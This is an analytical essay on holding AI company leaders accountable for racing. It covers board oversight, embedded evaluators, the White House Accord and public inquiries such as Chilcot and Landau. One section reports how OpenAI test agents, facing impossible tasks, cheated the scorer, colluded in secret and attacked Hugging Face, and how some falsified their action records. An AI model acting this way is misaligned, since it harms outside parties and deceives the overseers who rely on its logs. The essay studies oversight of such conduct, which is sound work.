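To hold a leader to account, a body needs independence from the leader, information the leader doesn't control, the freedom to publish its judgment, and the power to impose a consequence. Even a body that has all four may consist of a few people chosen only by company insiders, so it also matters whether the people exposed to the risk have any say in it.

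### The board that dismissed Altman

The board that fired Sam Altman in November 2023 had strong formal authority. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors owed their duty to the mission rather than to investors. Three of the six directors, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, held senior posts at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to remove Altman.

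The outside directors had struggled to learn what was happening at the company. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Directors who rely on the chief executive for information can't easily tell when it is wrong, and much of this board's evidence came from Sutskever, who worked at the company.

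The directors then said only that Altman had not been consistently candid, and gave no examples while staff and investors were deciding whom to support. Employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, and his departure put the sale at risk. A detailed public case might not have changed their minds, but the board was asking them to give up a great deal of money because of one vague accusation. Although the board could legally dismiss Altman, it could not keep the company together without him.

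The directors who took over hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI published a summary of the review in March 2024, and Altman rejoined the board the same day. According to the summary, the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI has not published the review itself, so outsiders can't check the summary against Toner's account.

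According to the summary, the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or "the pace of development". Toner's complaint about safety information suggests that honesty and safety were not entirely separate issues. But if the summary is right, the most dramatic attempt so far to hold an AI leader to account was about honesty towards the board, and the directors never decided whether OpenAI should be racing.

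### OpenAI's foundation and two attorneys general

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares in a new for-profit company and kept the right to appoint and remove that company's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who enforce charity law on the public's behalf, agreed not to oppose the change, subject to conditions.

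On questions of safety and security, the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own rules would allow it. The committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board but not sit on it. OpenAI must tell the attorneys general about significant changes to its governance.

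The committee's power over releases lets it impose a real consequence without firing anyone. But much of a race takes place before release, while a company trains its models and uses them in its own research. The conditions also don't require the committee to publish its decisions, so the public may never know whether it objected and was overruled.

Independence is the weakest part of the arrangement. When OpenAI reorganised, every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and Altman sat on both, so the people who could remove the company's directors were mostly those directors themselves. The attorneys general asked that, within a year, at least two foundation directors hold no seat on the company's board. That is an improvement, but the other directors could still outvote those two.

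The public has a say through the attorneys general, whom voters in California and Delaware elect. California's has already sued OpenAI over its runaway agents, though not under these conditions. People elsewhere have no such representative, and an attorney general can enforce only what the law or the agreement covers, which doesn't include the pace of development as such.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group who own no shares in the company and elect some of its directors. Its share of the board seats grew in stages. Its appointees include Reed Hastings, who co-founded Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan's appointment in April 2026 gave the trust's appointees a majority on the board, which is enough to dismiss Dario Amodei.

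The trustees are therefore more independent than OpenAI's foundation. But their power is less secure than it looks, because a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If the board dismissed Amodei, it would face the same danger OpenAI's directors faced in 2023, with far more money at stake.

The trust is entitled to advance notice of some major corporate decisions, but it depends on the company for most of its information. The public learns the trustees' views mainly from whom they appoint. The trustees also choose their own successors, so users and everyone else exposed to the risk have no say in who serves.

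In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its commitment to stop training when its safeguards fall behind. Under its policy, the board approves such changes after consulting the trust. Of the decisions these corporate bodies have considered, this is probably the closest to a decision to race. An opinion from the trustees, saying whether they thought competition justified the change and on what evidence, would have been a good example of the accountability that a necessity argument calls for.

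### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Demis Hassabis answers to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and through him to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet could dismiss Hassabis for going too fast, but its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control a majority of the shareholder votes, and Brin has told staff that the final race is under way. DeepMind asked for an ethics board when Google bought it in 2014, but Google never named its members. Years of talks about giving DeepMind a more independent legal structure ended in 2021 without one.

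Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive and controls most shareholder votes, so he can replace any director who tries to restrain him. Meta's Oversight Board is fairly independent, but it rules on posts and accounts and has no power over how the company develops AI. Elon Musk's xAI began as a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider more than profit, but had given up that status by 2024. SpaceX, which Musk also controls, bought xAI in February 2026. Neither man's board could punish him against his will.

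### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with access like an employee's, meant to solve the problem of information. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Such a test couldn't have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. It also can't show whether a company's monitoring covers all its internal uses of a model. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

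In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators ongoing access of this kind to verify its safety practices, report incidents and examine its training and models. Altman promised the same. By 15 October six people from METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack, were working at Anthropic. The company supplied them with equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Boero (2026) stresses that Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

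OpenAI named four assessors a month later, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman's promise. The terms vary a good deal:

| Team | Company | Subject | What the company can hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, six people | Anthropic | Safety practices and overall risk | Narrow categories of sensitive information |
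| Apollo Research, six people for four months | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | Confidential information, and some of what staff say |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Confidential information |
| Transluce, for six weeks | OpenAI | How well the company's own alignment tests work | Non-public information, and all results on models used only internally |
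| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | Confidential information |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves which staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, and can take complaints there directly. This gives the committee a source of information that doesn't pass through OpenAI's management.

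The rule about staff conversations matters most for racing. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing information based on what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from gossip. But suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers cut a test short because Google was about to release something. There may be no written record of that, so OpenAI could keep it out of the report by declining to attest to it. Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined an attestation and how that limited its conclusions, but readers still wouldn't learn what the engineer said about Google.

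The evaluators also vary in how independent they are. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks a lot like a contractor's, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the developer they assess. It also names the consultancy Accenture as another of its evaluators, although Accenture is also a business partner that brings Anthropic's models to corporate clients.

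### What METR found and what it could print

METR's 2026 work on Anthropic shows how far this kind of access can go. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI speeding up AI research, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the small sample, the coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of them made the results weak evidence about the overall risk.

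METR then got much more access for a second review, from August to October. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic had said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found a central estimate just below two in the private version, where Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

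The public sentence was true but misleading, and METR could point this out only because it had read both versions. This partly answers Rahul Sagar's doubt that outsiders can detect abuses of secrecy.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

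The companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated the speed-up. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though Brinsa reports that a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3 wouldn't have surprised them. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but different assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

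With a range that wide, readers need to see the evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic was using the argument that candour makes a race worse in a review of its own speed. METR could say which conclusions depended on hidden evidence, but not what the evidence was, and it admitted that readers had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, also acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

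Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had warned about this weeks earlier. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" because the science of losing control of AI is so young. Because accounting has agreed standards, an accountant can simply report that a company's books pass. No such standards exist for judging whether a model might try to escape human control, so an evaluator's verdict alone, however honest, gives other researchers little to test or build on.

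### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Large American banks have resident examiners, who work there for years and read internal records, which the law entitles them to see even if the bank objects. If they find dangerous practices, their agencies can order the bank to stop, fine it, and remove its executives and bar them from the industry.

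METR can do none of this. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, mainly because METR is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges also thinks METR is too small, with about 35 employees against Anthropic's thousands, and notes that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

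Gyges also complains about money. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Gyges replies that the free use is worth a lot of money, and traces some of METR's funding, through a RAND Corporation programme, to a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Banks pay for much of their own supervision too, but unlike the AI companies' support for METR, their fees are compulsory, so a bank can't stop paying because it dislikes what an examiner wrote.

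METR's published criticism of Anthropic is modest evidence that friendship hasn't kept METR from criticizing the company. It doesn't show what METR would do if it found something that could block a major release.

METR does have an advantage over bank examiners in that it can publish its findings. Examiners' findings are mostly confidential, and the public usually learns about them only after something goes wrong. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve disclosed that the bank had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. But examiners can impose consequences, which METR can't. A regulator that could do that and also publish its findings would be stronger than either.

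In November Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement. That would remove Gyges's objection about access if the law also stopped companies from choosing friendlier evaluators.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia as the companies at the meeting. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* lists Musk, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Pichai, Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang among those present. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that developers promise internal controls and monitoring, independent audits, and oversight by their own boards under the accord.

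The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that it was described as "morally binding" and that federal legislation is a possible next step.

The accord could still gain some legal force indirectly. If a company falsely tells customers that it follows the accord, a state could call that deceptive, as several states already say of OpenAI's other safety promises. If a developer copies the accord's terms into its safety framework, California law would require it to follow them.

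The accord may already have had some effect on conduct. OpenAI says its four assessors are a way of keeping its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. He also notes that OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention Altman's earlier and much stronger pledge of employee-like access. OpenAI could then measure itself against the easier of the two promises.

Board oversight is the weakest of the accord's safeguards because the same promise means very different things at each company. A trust that owns no shares chose most of Anthropic's board, while Zuckerberg can replace the Meta directors he answers to. Nobody at the White House asked the companies to justify their speed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

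### Speed and knowledge against control of the scope

Defenders of private oversight can reasonably argue that it moves faster than legislation. METR's staff were at work inside Anthropic little more than a month after Amodei's pledge, while the federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers had spent over a year in a Senate committee. Private evaluators can also hire people who understand how models are trained, and change their methods when a new danger appears. A company may show them information that it would hide from a regulator who could use it in court. METR reportedly got more access than it had expected.

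Critics reply that the company decides what the evaluators look at and how the public hears about it. Anthropic could decline METR's individual requests, and METR worked from records and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. Transluce can't publish results on models OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones a company would use to pull ahead. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes four levels of assurance for AI audits, finds that even the best current assessments lack features that are standard in older industries.

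Transluce partly agrees with the critics, since it says that embedded assessments can't replace other forms of public oversight. They could still do so in practice, because a legislator who hears that six independent experts already work inside a company may see less need for an inspector whom the company can't dismiss. But METR's reports also give that legislator far better material for writing a law than anyone had in 2024. I think the pilots are worth having, as long as nobody treats the company's consent as a permanent condition of oversight.

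### Who has judged a decision to race?

None of these bodies has published a judgment on whether a company was right to race. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release, and evaluators look for misbehaviour, weak safeguards or rising capabilities. A model could pass all of these checks while the company trained the next one faster than its leaders thought wise.

METR has come closest to testing the claim that racing is necessary, because it measured how fast Anthropic was moving. But measuring whether a company has doubled its speed doesn't show whether a rival left it no choice. To find that out, somebody would have to compare the company's claims about its rivals with the rivals' actual progress and precautions.

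METR has some of the access this would require. It now works with Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and private information about the pace of progress for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The participants approved which non-public information METR could disclose, so any of them could have stopped METR from publishing an unflattering comparison. METR's proposals for future assessments cover alignment, control and the acceleration of research, but not whether competition justified the risks a company took.

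Leaders who sincerely believe they have to race could submit their claims about a rival to an evaluator with access to both companies, and let it publish whether the evidence supports those claims. The evaluator could settle the facts about the rival, but it would have no more right than the company to decide how much danger everyone else should accept.

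## What can public inquiries into past decisions of necessity teach?

No AI company has yet let an evaluator publish a test of its claims about a rival, but investigators have tested several governments' claims that danger left them no choice. The *Report of the Landau Enquiry Commission of 1987* (1987) covered Israel's domestic security service, whose interrogators had used force on terrorism suspects and then lied about it in court. The Iraq Inquiry (2016) examined Britain's decision to join the 2003 American invasion of Iraq. The US Senate's intelligence committee investigated the CIA's secret prisons and brutal interrogations after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

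| | Landau Commission | Iraq Inquiry | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Two scandals over killings and false testimony | A disputed war, and no banned weapons found | News that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of interrogations |
| Powers | Could summon witnesses | None to compel, but the government promised its papers | Could issue subpoenas, but read CIA files by agreement |
| Time taken | Nearly five months in 1987 | Seven years, 2009 to 2016 | Nearly six years, 2009 to 2014 |
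| Kept secret | The rules on how much force to use | President Bush's side of his correspondence with Tony Blair, among other papers | The full report of more than 6,700 pages |
| Prosecutions for the conduct | None recommended | None | None |

### What the files showed

The investigators' most useful work was comparing public claims with private papers. In *Statement by Sir John Chilcot*, the Iraq Inquiry's chairman (Chilcot, 2016) recounted that Blair wrote to Bush on 28 July 2002 to assure him of British support "whatever". Parliament did not vote for war until the following March. In the same note Blair asked for United Nations authority, progress towards peace in the Middle East and a shift in public opinion, so he hadn't settled everything, but he had gone a long way towards committing himself before voters knew.

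That September, Blair described Iraq's weapons programmes to Parliament and the government published a dossier on them. The Chilcot inquiry found that both presented the threat with a certainty "that was not justified". Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses secret intelligence for ministers, had not established beyond doubt that Iraq was still making chemical or biological weapons. IBTimes UK's *Chilcot report* quotes a passage in which the inquiry distinguishes Blair's beliefs from the intelligence committee's judgements. The inquiry did not question his sincerity, and according to the New Statesman (2016) it did not accuse him of deliberately misleading Parliament.

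Many AI leaders who say racing is necessary are probably sincere too. But an executive who believes a rival is three months behind can still mislead the public by not disclosing that the company's own analysts estimate the gap at anywhere from three months to two years.

The Senate committee read more than six million pages of CIA records. It checked the 20 examples the agency had cited most often as proof that its methods worked, and found all of them wrong in some fundamental respect. In some cases the prisoner had given the information before the harsh treatment began, and in others the CIA already had it from another source. The committee did not interview the officers involved, because a criminal investigation was under way. The CIA and most of the committee's Republicans rejected the conclusion that the methods had failed. But the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, said that an internal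 CIA review had reached some of the same findings the agency was officially disputing.

The British and American investigators got most of this without legal compulsion, relying on governments that were willing, or at least under enough pressure, to open their files. Even so, CIA staff searched the computers that the Senate's investigators were using, and the agency's director later apologised. Only a private company's own board has comparable authority over it, so an inquiry into an AI company would need the power to compel documents.

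### Necessary on that date

Chilcot's committee asked specifically whether the invasion was necessary in March 2003. It decided that military action might have been necessary at some point, but that at the time Iraq posed no imminent threat, Britain and its allies could have continued to contain it for some time, and most of the Security Council wanted inspections to go on. The inspectors were reporting that Iraq's cooperation was far from perfect but improving. The committee also found that the American government alone had determined the timing of the invasion, although Blair had given Parliament Iraq's weapons as the reason for war.

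The necessity argument for racing blurs the same distinction. Even if a company must eventually build some system before a worse rival does, it may not have to release this model this month. If OpenAI moved GPT-4o's launch to the day before Google's, as Florida alleges, it based the date on a competitor's schedule.

Blair told the inquiry that nobody could have known how badly the occupation would go. Chilcot replied, "We do not agree that hindsight is required." Before the invasion, officials had identified the risks of civil strife, Iranian interference and al-Qaida activity. They had also warned Blair that war would increase the threat from al-Qaida and might let Iraq's weapons reach terrorists. Yet he told Parliament that the danger of terrorists with such weapons was a reason to invade.

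The equivalent at an AI company would be a memo warning that the company's speed would make its rivals hurry. An inquiry that found such a memo could criticise a leader for ignoring it, even before the outcome of the race was known. Judging people by what they knew can also help them. As late as 17 March 2003, the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee was telling Blair that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Chilcot thought somebody should have challenged this claim, which was wrong, but Blair didn't invent it.

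The attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised that Britain could go to war without another UN resolution. He then asked Blair to confirm that Iraq had committed further serious breaches of its obligations. Blair confirmed it the next day, and after seven years of investigation the inquiry couldn't establish exactly what he based this on. Blair wanted to act, and he was also the one who certified that the condition for acting was met. A company is in the same position when it invokes a competitor clause in its safety framework after deciding for itself that a rival lacks comparable safeguards.

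### How an exception became a procedure

The Los Angeles Times' *3 Shin Bet Investigators Suspended for Perjury* describes two scandals that preceded the Landau Commission. In 1984 security agents beat two captured bus hijackers to death, and officials lied to two inquiries to shift the blame to an army officer. In May 1987 the Supreme Court ruled that agents had perjured themselves in the case of another officer, who had served seven years in prison after they forced him to confess to treason. The commission, led by the former Supreme Court judge Moshe Landau, found that interrogators had routinely used physical pressure and lied about it in court for 16 years.

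The Landau Commission condemned Shin Bet agents for lying but accepted their use of pressure in interrogations. It held that interrogators could use "a moderate degree of physical coercion" when psychological methods failed, because Israeli criminal law excused a person who chose the lesser evil out of necessity. It thought this defense could apply even when an attack was not imminent. It put its directives on permitted methods in the secret part of its report. According to JTA's *Report finds Shin Bet used coercion to extract confessions*, the commission opposed prosecuting the agents, partly because trials would severely disrupt the service. Oren Gross would have kept the law unchanged and let the public judge each breach, whereas the commission excused past breaches and wrote a rule to cover future ones.

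The lying continued after 10 June 1987, when the commission said it had ended. The head of the investigations unit told his agents that day not to lie in court, but more than six weeks later, three of them gave the commission itself a false account of how a 23-year-old prisoner, Awad Hamdan, had died.

The commission had recommended that the State Comptroller, Israel's national auditor, check whether interrogators obeyed the new rules. The comptroller's *Summary of the Report of the Review regarding Interrogations* (2000) covers 1988 to 1992, when a Palestinian uprising put interrogators under great pressure. At the facility in Gaza, senior and experienced interrogators knowingly and systematically broke the rules, and some interrogators still lied to courts and to their own superiors. The comptroller accepted that the rules made it hard, and sometimes impossible, to get results as fast as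 the service demanded. But she wrote that the service's leaders should have asked openly for new rules or a new law, and obeyed the existing rules in the meantime "whatever the consequences".

A company could get into the same trouble by publishing a safety framework that its staff can't follow at the speed its leaders want. Anthropic at least changed its rules openly when it loosened its framework in February 2026. In Israel, by contrast, a parliamentary committee kept even the summary of the comptroller's findings secret until 2000, so for years the public couldn't learn from them whether the reform had worked.

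In September 1999 the Supreme Court struck down the system that Landau had approved. It ruled that necessity is a defence for someone who improvises in an emergency, but can't authorise officials to use force under standing instructions. Parliament would have to pass a law to give interrogators that authority. An interrogator could still plead necessity afterwards, and the attorney general could issue guidelines on when not to prosecute.

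That gap allowed the exception to expand again. In 2007 two Israeli human rights groups, B'Tselem and HaMoked, published the testimony of 73 Palestinian detainees. The groups admitted that the sample was not representative, but concluded that superiors were approving violent methods in advance under fixed instructions. In *Tbeish v. Attorney General* (2018), the Israeli Supreme Court upheld a decision not to open a criminal investigation of interrogators who had used "special means" on a Hamas suspect. It also upheld the guidelines and accepted that a danger could be days or even weeks away. *Revise Your Syllabi* (2019) argues that this amounts to a new authorisation for torture. The legal scholar Shany points out that the guidelines forbid methods that amount to torture under international law, but has also called the service's standards for declaring an emergency lax.

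According to the Senate committee, CIA lawyers cited the Israeli example in November 2001 while drafting a possible necessity defence. Competitor clauses could spread similarly if each company treated another's exception as a precedent.

### What happened to those responsible

Blair had been out of office for nine years when the Iraq Inquiry reported. By the inquiry's count, more than 200 British citizens had died as a result of the conflict, and at least 150,000 Iraqis by July 2009. In the Tony Blair Institute's *Statement in Response to The Report of the Chilcot Iraq Inquiry* (2016), Blair accepted responsibility "in full – without exception or excuse" and expressed sorrow for the families of the dead. He named no penalty, and nobody imposed one beyond the damage to his reputation, which is almost exactly Walzer's complaint about Weber's hero.

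The delay in the Chilcot inquiry was itself a wrong. Cameron (2016), in *2016 Statement on the Chilcot Inquiry*, told the House of Commons that the bereaved families had waited too long. The delay came partly from a long argument with officials over publishing Blair's notes to Bush, and partly from giving the people whom the inquiry meant to criticise a chance to reply, which was fair to them. Few voters will ever read the final report, which runs to 2.6 million words according to MPR News' *Iraq inquiry chief* (2016).

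The American investigations led to more change. The year after the Senate committee published its summary, Congress limited interrogators across the government to the methods in the army's manual. The committee existed because of an earlier inquiry. In 1975 and 1976, senators led by Frank Church investigated the CIA's plots to kill foreign leaders and the intelligence agencies' spying on Americans, and the Senate then set up the permanent committee to oversee those agencies. It had the staff and standing to investigate the abuses after 2001, though it didn't prevent them.

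### The attack on Hugging Face

The closest AI equivalent so far is METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was running tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software using one particular flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

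OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that this was unethical and outside their task, but went along to help the others. They thought the scorer would check how they had got their answers, but it didn't, so they could have cheated without attacking anyone.

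Some agents also learned to make the record show one action while they took another. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined, always in small tests, though they couldn't rule out subtler cases. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company never intended to release. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI didn't realise its own models were responsible until at least a week after the first signs of trouble. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

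The investigators were two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts. After they reported that the material was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, and they ended up with about 1,300. They published on 26 August, six weeks after the attack ended.

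Three people couldn't read that much text in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to summarise the evidence. The model had accounted for about 5 per cent of the attacking agents, whereas Chilcot's committee didn't have to rely on a participant in the events for its summaries. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes, its summaries tended to reflect the viewpoint of the agents they described, and it might have misled the investigators without their noticing.

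### The questions METR did not examine

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions before METR began. They covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, whether they worked together, and whether the test encouraged them. OpenAI also chose the dates. The agreement left out how well the company's safeguards worked, how far the agents had broken into other systems, how training had produced this behaviour, and whether OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were adequate. It also left out the agents' later break-in at OpenAI.

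OpenAI addressed some of these matters in its own report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which agents were rewarded after using unintended methods, such as exploiting a flaw to copy the answer. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen that report before publication and didn't check it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the two reports came out on the same day, and that OpenAI's was 37 pages long and the outsiders' was 91.

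None of the seven questions was about speed. Readers of METR's report don't learn whether anyone at OpenAI wanted to strengthen the safeguards before running so many agents, who decided to go ahead, or whether a competitor's progress affected the schedule. Competition may have played no part, but the report gives no evidence either way.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version contained more than 100. According to the investigators, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it in the report. They also admit that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this worry influenced some of their drafting and redaction choices. They stand by their conclusions, and there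 is no reason to doubt them. But an inquiry whose investigators didn't need to be invited back wouldn't have to make those choices.

A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the forum copy of the report, blamed OpenAI for the terms of the investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, and suggested that legislators require this after serious incidents. METR had called in July for independent investigations of this kind, with a wider scope than it got.

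### What governments have asked

Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August as part of an investigation into the attack, Axios reported. California says its subpoenas produced little, but its lawsuit may obtain more because a judge can order the company to hand over documents. Australia's government responded to the Medicare breach by planning a crackdown on AI, according to *Information Age*.

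These efforts could uncover a good deal, but prosecutors are looking for broken laws, and ministers are considering what new laws to make. A prosecutor who found an email about beating Google might use it to show a motive for negligence, but would have no particular reason to find out whether Google was really close or whether OpenAI could safely have waited. Companies also tend to fight document requests harder when each document might increase a fine.

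### What an inquiry into racing would need

An inquiry could borrow most of its questions from Chilcot:

1. What did the leaders believe about their rival's progress and safeguards, and how sure did the evidence allow them to be?
2. How dangerous did they think their own pace was, and what pace would they have chosen without the rival?
3. What slower course was open to them on that date, and who argued for it?
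4. Did anyone warn them that their speed would make others hurry?
5. Did they tell the public the same things that they told one another?

To answer them, investigators would need the power to demand papers and testimony from the company and its domestic rivals. They couldn't demand these from a company in China, but to judge the decision they would mainly need the file the leaders had at the time, which the company holds. Intelligence agencies could then tell the investigators in private how accurate that file was.

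The government shouldn't appoint only its own people to an inquiry into racing, since it may want to win the race as much as the companies do. One of the Landau Commission's three members had run Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. His experience was no doubt useful, but a panel drawn from the security world was likely to sympathise with the case for force. An inquiry into racing would need some members with technical knowledge and others with no stake in AI, including people from outside the company's home country.

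Investigators would also have to choose between getting answers and punishing people. The National Transportation Safety Board can issue subpoenas but can't punish anyone, and American law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, so witnesses have less to lose by being frank. Walzer would object that this leaves out punishment. A legislature could answer him by leaving punishment to a separate court or regulator, which would have to prove its own case. The legislature should also bar the inquiry from drafting rules for future exceptions, as Landau's commission did.

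A fixed deadline, perhaps six months, would prevent another seven-year wait. Someone independent of the company would decide what to redact and say publicly what kind of material had been removed. The company would then have to respond to each recommendation by a set date, as the US Department of Transportation must respond to the National Transportation Safety Board within 90 days.

Public inquiries would not work without records. The State Comptroller wrote that accurate records of interrogations were practically the only way to monitor them fully. Since the Musk trial, executives have had more reason to avoid writing things down, so the law would have to require a company to record its reasons whenever a rival led it to relax a safeguard or release a model sooner. Leaders could still write a misleading record, but they would risk colleagues later testifying about what was really said.

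### Inquiries that come too late

One objection is that inquiries come after the harm. The Chilcot inquiry reported 13 years after the invasion of Iraq, and no inquiry could follow a catastrophe that killed everyone.

But an inquiry can begin before a policy has led to its worst result. Air-crash investigators also study near misses, and a race produces many decisions to examine before any disaster. Legislators could now investigate the GPT-4o launch, Anthropic's change to its framework, or the safeguards around OpenAI's July tests. The people who made those decisions are still in charge and will make similar ones again. METR published its report four weeks after agreeing the terms with OpenAI, so a narrow investigation can be quick. A permanent body wouldn't lose months finding staff and negotiating access.

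Expecting an inquiry might also affect the decision itself, for the reason Luban gave about publicity. A leader who knew investigators would read the file within a year would have more reason to seek a second opinion on how close the rival was. This deterrent is weak for a leader who thinks winning will make them untouchable, and it fails altogether if the first serious mistake is so catastrophic that no inquiry can follow.

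For that case, the questions would have to come before the decision. A permanent body could put them to a company about to start a large training run and publish its view of the answers, even if it had no power to stop the run. Anthropic's postponed run is due to begin in January, so there is still time to ask its leaders what they know about their rivals that makes it necessary to start then.
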